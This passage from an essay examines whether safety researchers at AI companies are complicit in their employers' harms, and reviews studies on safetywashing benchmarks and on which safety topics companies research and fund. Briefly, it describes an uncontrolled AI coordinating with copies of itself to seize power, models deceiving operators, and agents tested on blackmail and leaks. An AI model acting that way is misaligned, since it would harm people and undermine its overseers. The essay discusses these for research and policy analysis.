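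Gardner's argument also applies to anyone thinking of quitting. He imagines kidnappers who threaten to torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one. He sympathises with the view that everyone has as much reason to prevent other people's wrongs as their own, so a person can become an accomplice by failing to prevent a wrong. Most of us are better placed to prevent our own wrongs, so failing to step in often doesn't make us accomplices. But a safety researcher may be unusually well placed to prevent the company's wrongs. If the company would have released the model with a worse filter without them, a researcher who left to avoid complicity would also have to justify leaving.

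Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. A précis with the same title, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), separates it from full participation, where people commit a wrong together, and from involvement that contributes nothing, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past. An essay on the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice bears:

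blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is responsibility, meaning how freely the person acted and how much they knew about their contribution and about the wrong. B is how bad the wrong was. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was and how close to the wrong. S is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the researcher's case looks like this:

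| Wrong and the researcher's state of mind | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release; half suspects the danger | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Release; knows the danger | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Release; knows, and partly shares the aim of beating the rival at any cost | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Lobbying; knows about it | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |

The researcher's blame for the release doubles once they learn about the danger, even though the filter is the same. They bear very little blame for the lobbying, because many other people's work also helped pay for it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, because they are not responsible for the act.

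The formula is better for comparing cases than for measuring blame. Sharing a wrongdoer's purpose adds the same amount to the score whether the wrong is a fraud or a massacre. Someone who shares the purpose but contributes nothing also gets a positive score, although Lepora and Goodin don't count such a person as complicit.

Owning company shares may make it easier for staff to adopt the company's purpose as their own. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of planning to remain financially comfortable with leaving the company or seeing its equity lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why Carlsmith would take equity at all, arguing that a person who may have to judge further training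 or deployment unsafe shouldn't lose huge sums by doing so.

### Who controls an obedient AI

Some critics object to the aim of making AI controllable. Rulers and companies have always depended on people, who get tired, leak secrets, misunderstand orders or refuse them. An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants does none of these things, so its operator needs to win over fewer people. If several groups have such systems, the group most determined to seize control may have the advantage. Controllable systems are also easier to sell, which speeds up development. Some people who accept this argument think researchers should consider keeping safety advances private, as many already do with advances in capability.

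Defenders reply that an AI system nobody controls would be worse, because it could coordinate with copies of itself and take power for its own ends without human helpers. This reply is strong if someone will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, but weaker if the alternative is to build it later or not at all. It also fails when fear of losing control is holding someone back. A would-be dictator who worries that an AI army might turn on its owner would welcome better safety techniques, and this dangerous form of risk compensation might lead him to build one.

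Some kinds of safety work would help a power grab more than others. Showing that a model deceives its operators gives nobody a new tool for ruling people, and may make a would-be dictator hesitate. Monitoring a model for signs that it is working against its operators probably helps a power grab less than training it to pursue their goals. The instruction hierarchy is more worrying because it puts the model provider's rules above everyone else's. A model that refused certain orders even from its developer would make a power grab harder, though few customers would pay extra for that.

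It is difficult to blame safety staff as a group because colleagues with the same job title can do work with different effects. Someone who makes a model more obedient gives the company more control, but someone who publishes evidence of deception does not.

### Alignment as product development

Dai argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that companies have turned alignment into the ordinary work of building something people will buy. The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Nielsen also singled out. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, and Anthropic adapted it for Claude. People, or in Claude's case another AI model, compared pairs of answers and chose the more helpful, harmless and honest one. Each company trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions to improve the chatbot. Dai compares this to the focus groups that companies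 have long used in product design and marketing.

The values also suit a product. It is easier to choose values that make a chatbot generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to average people's preferences than to deal with serious disagreement. Dai also thinks the training changed how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do. Training a model not to use racial slurs, for example, hadn't removed stereotypes. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they came up with "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent.

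Newer safety work partly answers this. OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within the target it has permission to attack measures what the model does, not how polite it sounds. But customers who hand tasks to a model also want it to respect such limits, so the example supports Dai's claim that alignment work is product work. This overlap does no harm in itself, but there is a problem with safety research that customers would not notice was missing.

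Dai doesn't conclude that safety staff are to blame. Dai believes that most people at OpenAI aren't there only to get rich, but that an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members. Dai says outright that the essay isn't advising anyone to stop doing alignment research. The essay's claim is about effects, and a reader could accept all of it and still take a job at Anthropic.

### The case against taking the job

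Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, advises against safety jobs at frontier AI developers for four reasons. Safety researchers can't catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complex. Their methods for inspecting and aligning models also help to build products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas. Competition changes a company's priorities, and managers can move staff to work they didn't join to do. A visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

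Derek Shiller, a commenter, asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt replied that it depended on the work. Remmelt would welcome staff who narrowed what a model is for and who may use it, as engineers do with other machines, but would rather a company openly admit to being reckless than hire safety staff mostly for show. Remmelt accepts that no company will do this. Without the admission, dismissing the safety staff might leave the public no better informed and the models less safe.

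Shiller replied that even a mostly ceremonial job could be worth taking, because safety staff can see what is happening inside the company and talk to the people making models more capable. They can also leave a record of internal warnings, become whistleblowers or be in place if the company's politics change. Remmelt thought the jobs might do good on balance if some employees did blow the whistle, but doubted that people who stayed quiet now would speak up later. The strength of Shiller's argument depends on how often safety staff actually do these things.

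80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose job board listed the roles, also disagreed. Its staff thought that working at a leading AI company could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. Remmelt complained that people could click through to the jobs without reading any warning. The organisation restored links to its advice that it had accidentally removed, and took down a listing for a prompt engineer, but kept others. Its updated article, *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), says that events over the previous year had increased the organisation's concerns, but still concludes that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person.

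Another argument against these jobs is that safety research burdens only careful developers. If safety work makes a company richer, staff may be helping it entrench its power, but if the work slows the company down, they may be helping a reckless rival take the lead. A critic can't make both charges about the same safeguard at the same time. The burden argument also gives staff little reason to feel guilty. Its proposed remedy is more policy work and regulation that makes every company adopt the safeguards, which researchers would still need to develop.

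### Seeking power in order to make AI safe

Another criticism is that the wider AI safety community, including its members in companies, charities and government, uses structurally power-seeking strategies. Its members raise large sums, seek posts in governments and companies, try to influence which values AI systems have, favour people who share their concerns when hiring, and keep some research secret. These strategies tend to increase the community's power whatever its motives are. These critics don't accuse safety advocates of being selfish, and they add that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power.

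Outsiders can't easily tell a person who seeks power to prevent a disaster from one who simply wants power, because both often do the same things, so people resist both. Critics have faulted safety advocates for relying on billionaires' money and for supporting companies that keep their models closed, and a movement for openly available AI has formed partly in opposition to them. According to this argument, safety advocates should do more work that informs the public or stops anyone from gaining too much power, and should care less about whether decision-makers already share their worries.

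This shifts attention from safety staff's motives to the checks on their influence. Suppose two researchers each persuade a company to delay a model, but only one publishes the evidence. Both have made the model safer, but the one who kept the evidence inside the company has also increased its control over what the public knows. Secrecy is sometimes right, for instance when a finding would help someone build a weapon. Even then, the researcher could show the evidence to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims.

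### "Someone else would have done it"

Gardner tests this defence on an arms dealer who argues that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer may be right that the total number of weapons sold would be the same, but he has to justify his own sales, not a competitor's. His deals prevent similar ones by others, but he can't simply subtract those from his own. He can cite the prevented deals in his defence only if he sells weapons in order to prevent them, and plainly he doesn't.

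*An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on services that reduce the harm of drug use, gives a similar example. If Red sells Pat a gun and Pat uses it for murder, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. Replaceability is no defence in Kutz's theory either, because participants can be complicit without making a difference. Lepora and Goodin give replaceability some weight. If another researcher would readily have built the filter, this researcher's part was less essential to the release, so C would be lower than the 0.9 in the table, but still above zero.

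Unlike the arms dealer, a safety researcher may actually have joined a company because the likely replacement would do worse work. But the fact that someone else would have done the job also reduces the credit the researcher can claim. If an equally good colleague would have built the filter, the researcher can't claim to have prevented an attack that the colleague's filter would also have prevented.

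A safety researcher's replacement would rarely do identical work, and the differences can matter a lot. If the researcher's filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests and the replacement's would have stopped 90 percent, the researcher has halved the number that get through. But if the replacement would have needed six more months, the researcher has also brought the scams, the revenue and the lobbying forward by six months.

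### "Better us than them"

Companies use a version of the same defence. OpenAI has said that stopping the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be risky and difficult because the benefits are so large and so many developers are working on it. Dai reads this cynically as a claim that somebody will make a lot of money, so it "might as well be us". Dai describes Anthropic as arguing that researchers need the most capable models to understand their risks. Anthropic has also argued that a careful company at the frontier can shape the norms that others follow.

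Remmelt points out that staff at three competing companies could all say they are moving faster to keep out somebody less careful. They can't all be the most careful, but each can use the belief that they are as a reason to speed up.

The argument for joining the race can fail even if a company is right that it would be more careful than its rivals. Suppose two companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whichever wins. A third company enters, and the extra competition raises the chance to 20 percent if either of the original companies wins. The newcomer is more careful, so the chance is 10 percent if it wins. If each company is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 16.7 percent, higher than before. In this example, the newcomer reduces the danger only if its chance of winning is above 50 percent.

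Shaping norms could change that. If the newcomer's example led both rivals to adopt safeguards that cut their chance from 20 percent to 16, the overall chance would be 14 percent, slightly lower than if the newcomer had stayed out. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on how much its rivals copy it and whether they would have taken the same steps anyway.

Remmelt's post quotes Oliver Habryka, who said the Lightcone offices, a workspace for AI safety researchers, closed partly because of worries about Anthropic. As Habryka described it, the company planned to build powerful AI to gain "a seat at the table" and then be more careful than others. Habryka didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but it relied on the character of Anthropic's leaders. Habryka felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed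 in 2022.

Joining an existing company is a different decision from founding one, because the race is already under way. A researcher has to weigh how much more careful they would make the company against how much they would speed it up. "Better us than them" doesn't answer that, because it compares companies rather than the difference one employee would make.

### Whether to leave

Doctors in commercial clinics face a similar choice. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's theory of complicity to a fertility clinic that advertises unproven extra treatments and urges its doctors to use them routinely. A doctor who offers them is complicit, because the clinic can't sell most of them without doctors. This creates some blame, but other considerations can outweigh it, and whether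 the doctor is to blame overall depends on how the doctor responds.

Stanbury and colleagues don't require the doctor to resign. The doctor might respond adequately by challenging the clinic, playing a smaller part in the practice, or being open about it and justifying it while raising concerns. But the response must be more than a token gesture. A doctor who avoids the treatments but says nothing about colleagues who use them contributes nothing and so isn't complicit, but still has some responsibility to act.

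Before the launch, the researcher with the filter could likewise put the warning about scams in writing, ask the managers to delay, or refuse to sign off on the release. If the company ignored the warning, the researcher would be less to blame than a colleague who had noticed the same danger and kept quiet.

Staying at an AI company can be right even for someone who bears some blame. Lepora and Goodin wrote about humanitarian work, where feeding starving people may mean giving supplies to a warlord. Aid workers may be right to do this as the lesser evil, but Lepora and Goodin insist that it is still an evil, even when done with good intentions. Similarly, a safety researcher might rightly stay to prevent a disaster while admitting that the work also helps the company do things it shouldn't.

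Leaving can also be right for someone who has done nothing wrong. A researcher might discover that the company had hidden the results of its safety tests, or might do more good at a university or a regulator. Some safety staff have resigned over their employer's conduct. Resigning alerts the public to a possible problem, but the company also loses the person who knew about it, and may hire someone less inclined to object.

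## Studies of what safety research measures and which topics companies study

People often can't tell safety work from work that simply makes a model better, though the arguments about complicity assume they can. When a company announces progress on safety, it usually cites a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. If the score rose only because the new model is more capable, the company would have got the same result without a safety team. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is called safetywashing, and researchers have measured how far common benchmarks allow it.

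### Correlating safety scores with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether language models that do well on ordinary tests also do well on safety tests. To measure capability, they collected each model's results on 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separates the models, and took that sum as each model's capability score. This score captured 70.8 percent of the variation in benchmark results among the 26 chat models they studied. A tiny Qwen model scored −7.56 and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

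Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, then calculated each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models:

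| Model | Capability score | Safety score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 30 |
| B | −2 | 42 |
| C | 0 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 55 |
| E | 4 | 61 |

The rankings agree except that B and C swap places. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here that is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. Anyone who knows how capable these models are can therefore guess their order on the safety test almost exactly, though this doesn't mean that capability causes 90 percent of safety.

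A straight line fitted to the table rises by 3.75 points of safety for each point of capability, and it predicts a safety score of about 68 percent for a new model with a capability score of 6. If the developer advertised a record 68 percent as a result of its safety research, that would be safetywashing, because the model's capability alone predicts that score. If model C had scored 68 percent, it would be 22 points above the line, and its capability would not explain the difference.

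For comparison, American students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40 percent low.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

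| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| People or AI judges like the model's answers | Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench | 62.1, 78.7 |
| It recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| It answers questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 77.7, 88.8 |
| It shows less bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 28.5, 33.2 |
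| It resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its refusals | Three attack methods | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| It doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1 to −87.5 |

The computing power used in training predicted many of these scores about as well as capability did. The correlation between computing power and TruthfulQA scores was 83.1 percent, so a developer could expect a better "truthfulness" score just from training a bigger model. The negative results were that more capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

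The choice of formula can also decide whether a measure tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives its answers with 60 percent confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but gives its answers with 99 percent confidence scores about 0.098. The second model gets the better score despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that left out p(1 − p) had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

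Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to public relations, to researchers who want safety grants, and to a tendency to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Their company example is Google DeepMind, which reported better results on some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety gain. The answers to these questions are stated in the text, and BBQ's creators included them as a point of comparison. Scores on them have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Using the word "safety" broadly makes safetywashing easier. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's web articles from 2015 to 2025 grouped reliability, security, governance and transparency under one theme of AI safety, while its research papers kept these topics further apart.

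None of this shows which safety work makes money, because customers may pay for a safety property that is quite separate from capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, correlated negatively with capability, but businesses that offer chatbots to their customers want it, and they also want the instruction hierarchy.

### Objections and later tests

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work for the forum LessWrong, where commenters raised two problems with the method. First, more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety work too, so a high correlation might reflect successful safety research. Second, the correlation depends on which models are included. If the developer of model B in the example gives it special training that raises its safety score from 42 to 70 percent, the correlation across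 all five models falls from 90 to 40 percent, though the benchmark is the same. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and may not hold for later models, and suggested comparing only models built with similar techniques.

The other problem is that a correlation of ranks ignores the size of the differences. If five models score 50.0, 50.2, 50.4, 50.6 and 50.8 percent in order of capability, the correlation is 100 percent, but capability has hardly improved safety. A technique that added 20 points would stand out. Adamk accepted that a benchmark like this would be less open to safetywashing than its correlation suggests.

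adamk and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that do not shrink as models grow, because they predict that capability researchers will solve the others anyway. But they also hope for training methods that make safety rise with capability. If a benchmark's correlation with capability went from low to high after such a method was discovered, that would be evidence of success, so the correlation should be reported with its earlier values.

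In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models alike. Safety benchmarks often didn't, and two benchmarks of bias, or two of whether a model refuses harmful requests, could rank the same models quite differently. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same concept, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues note that a concept like bias may have several real dimensions, in which case weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't mean they are bad.

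They also found that BBQ's accuracy score works more as a test of reasoning than of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a customer may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

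The evidence is less settled for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A model may therefore score well because it is too weak to complete the task, which may help explain why the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of the 18 models compared. On another benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of 21 models.

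Wang and colleagues also show how much a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues' main results come from 26 models, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though a correlation above 80 percent is unlikely to vanish.

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed a good deal in safety depending on who had made them, which bears directly on whether safety is a by-product of better models. After they adjusted for those scores, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and over half of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The study included only a few models per developer, and the knowledge tests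 may miss some abilities that matter to agents. Still, the pattern suggests that safety depends on companies' choices as well as on the size of their models.

### What companies publish

Companies also choose which problems to study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, counting only research on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They then asked how each topic might affect a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

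| Topic | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help design better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Prevents embarrassment and opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators, and lets companies shape the tests |
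| Power-seeking | 3 | May limit the independence that makes agents valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Offers little for present products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents leaks |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | May cause alarm, invite regulation or create legal liability |
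| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | Nobody knows whom to blame for a failure |
| Control (limiting the damage a disloyal model could do) | 0 | Brings little publicity and suggests the company distrusts its own models |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Three of them have an obvious use in today's products or in dealing with regulators. Interpretability, the fourth, fits this pattern less well because customers hardly see it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to commercial incentives, because Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it.

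IAPS expected model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design to stay neglected without outside money. It thought companies would do somewhat more control research if outsiders showed that control worked. In the LessWrong discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader asked why control wasn't also listed as neglected, since there were no papers on it and few incentives to write any.

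In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) defined safety more broadly, to include harm from products already in use. They compared six American universities with five companies, Delaney's three plus Meta and Microsoft. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They credited each paper to institutions in proportion to their share of its authors. On this measure, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so the companies didn't neglect safety as a whole.

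The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. Both shares are small, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harm, but their data can't separate the two causes.

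The individual topics show the influence of commerce better than the totals do. Universities wrote over twice as many papers on generative AI as companies did, 3,578 against 1,527. They wrote 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medicine to the companies' 9. But on false answers and coding errors, universities wrote 28 papers and companies 24, so companies gave this topic about twice the share of their output that universities did. Customers notice when a model gets things wrong, but they may not notice, or may not mind, when it is persuasive or habit-forming. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots.

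Citations show whose questions other researchers take up. The companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858, although the companies published far fewer papers.

### Newer counts

Safety research has grown a lot since these studies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 had authors from Google DeepMind, 74 had authors from OpenAI and 51 had authors from Anthropic. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders listed in the post.

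The count allows only a rough comparison between company research and the whole field, because the periods and categories differ. Interpretability made up 28 percent of the conference papers and 24 percent of Delaney's company papers. Delaney's human feedback category made up 39 percent of the company papers, while its nearest equivalents, alignment training and the supervision of stronger models, made up 27 percent of the conference papers. Companies lean towards work that makes chatbots more useful, but other researchers study much the same things.

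They also neglect mostly the same topics. The post found nine papers on control, five on model organisms and 27 on agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as goals and agency mathematically. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also counted conference papers, found that agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Research on attacking, defending and limiting models rose from 18 to 60 percent as companies released chatbots. The 2020 shares are unreliable because there were so few safety papers that year. Part of the decline in agent foundations is also unrelated to profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of the field, moved away from it because it doubted that the work would produce results in time.

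### What publication counts leave out

Companies have good reasons not to publish some safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model could help attackers, and that a method that makes models safer and more capable could help competitors. Companies therefore probably do more robustness research than the 10 papers suggest.

Companies keep even more of their capability research secret than of their safety research, which distorts estimates of the share that is about safety. Imagine a company with 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its work. The LessWrong post *How much of AI labs research is safety* has this problem. It classified publications by title and found that the safety share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI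 up to 2025. Commenters replied that companies publish little of the work that improves their main models, and that Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of ordinary science. The post also left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which included work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had thought that Anthropic might keep studying model organisms against its commercial interest, and it did.

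Companies rarely publish papers on the safeguards they build into products. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their collection on the filters that companies use to moderate model outputs. Control research is almost absent from conferences, yet OpenAI's automatic monitoring of GPT-6 Astra is a form of control. Judging companies by their papers would miss this work.

### Which research companies are likely to fund

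A company has a commercial reason to fund safety research when a customer would notice the result, when a regulator asks for it, or when it prevents a public embarrassment. This includes training models to follow instructions, give fewer false answers and resist hostile inputs, as well as testing them for dangerous abilities. However, a company that designs its own tests has an incentive to make them easy to pass. Interpretability also gets plenty of attention, though this seems to have more to do with researchers' interests than with sales.

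Incidents can give companies a commercial reason to study a neglected topic. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would study power-seeking more once their systems began to show it. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident led to the hacking test that OpenAI used to promote GPT-6 Astra.

Companies have less reason to fund safety by design and the mathematical study of agents, because the benefits come late, if ever. Governments can fund some of this work, and a British research agency has put £59 million into AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Companies should become more interested in research on interacting AI systems as they sell more agents, but as long as nobody can tell whose system caused a failure, each company will still be tempted to leave that research to the others.

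Companies have the least incentive to do research that succeeds by finding fault with their own products. A study showing that a chatbot makes some users dependent could hurt sales, invite regulation and supply evidence for a lawsuit. Outsiders don't face these risks, but they lack the companies' records of how people use the product, which Strauss and colleagues argue the companies have little reason to share.

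## Market evidence on whether safety raises revenue

Training on human feedback is the usual example of safety work that made money. Nielsen considers it crucial to ChatGPT's success, and Dai treats it as ordinary product design. The best early evidence comes from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI researchers trained to follow instructions.

### What human feedback did for GPT-3

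Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write answers to thousands of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers tested the resulting model on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training.

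Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks these customers wanted done. A company with no interest in safety would also have had good reason to invest in alignment.

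InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 mostly in accuracy and in following instructions. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a text the customer supplied, it made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3, but without that instruction it produced no less. When asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was also no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked even if that could cause harm.

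Training on feedback lowered scores on some standard tests, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. They cared about the loss because customers may choose a less aligned model if safety training makes the aligned one less capable. But their experiment measured contractors' opinions, not sales. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and they were not asked what the better answers were worth.

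### How much ChatGPT owed to the method

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI until the start of 2021, doubted that this work had sped up AI much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Christiano thought RLHF would matter more later, but that other people would have developed it by then anyway. In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

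*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared about two months after ChatGPT launched, when UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users. In the comments, one reader was baffled by Christiano's view. The reader said that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other company focused on capabilities had set up such training except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from the same team. The reader estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

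Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to things other than human feedback. It was easy to use, it talked directly to the public, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Christiano thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. After a reader put total AI investment for 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 10 billion, and estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released it. That estimate covers the whole product, so the part due to human feedback would be smaller.

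OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, a model trained by imitation, and then text-davinci-003, a successor trained on human feedback. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Another commenter, who had tried the older model in conversation, found ChatGPT far better. These comparisons don't settle the argument, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data between the two text-davinci models.

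The second comparison was with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. The reader who had challenged Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it by imitation and called the result "economically unviable". If that is right, human feedback determined whether a chatbot could be sold. But the reader was an outsider guessing at how Microsoft had trained it.

The InstructGPT experiment is good evidence that the method made a better product. There is weaker evidence that it brought the investment race forward by much, because other companies would probably have found the method, or something nearly as good, within a few years. Christiano also thought that a delay would have been partly undone later, because investment would have risen faster once people realised they had underestimated AI.

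### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed a prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares to the public must describe its business and risks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, up from 1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least 100,000 dollars over the previous twelve months. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

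New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1*, by OnlyCFO, quotes a disclosure that models released in the six months to September accounted for over 80 percent of revenue from July to September. Revenue that quarter was 16.8 billion dollars, so these models brought in more than 13 billion. In the September draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

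A safety test that delays a release therefore delays income, though less of it than these figures suggest, because many customers would keep paying for the old model in the meantime. The figures also can't show why customers moved to the new models, which may have been more capable, safer or both.

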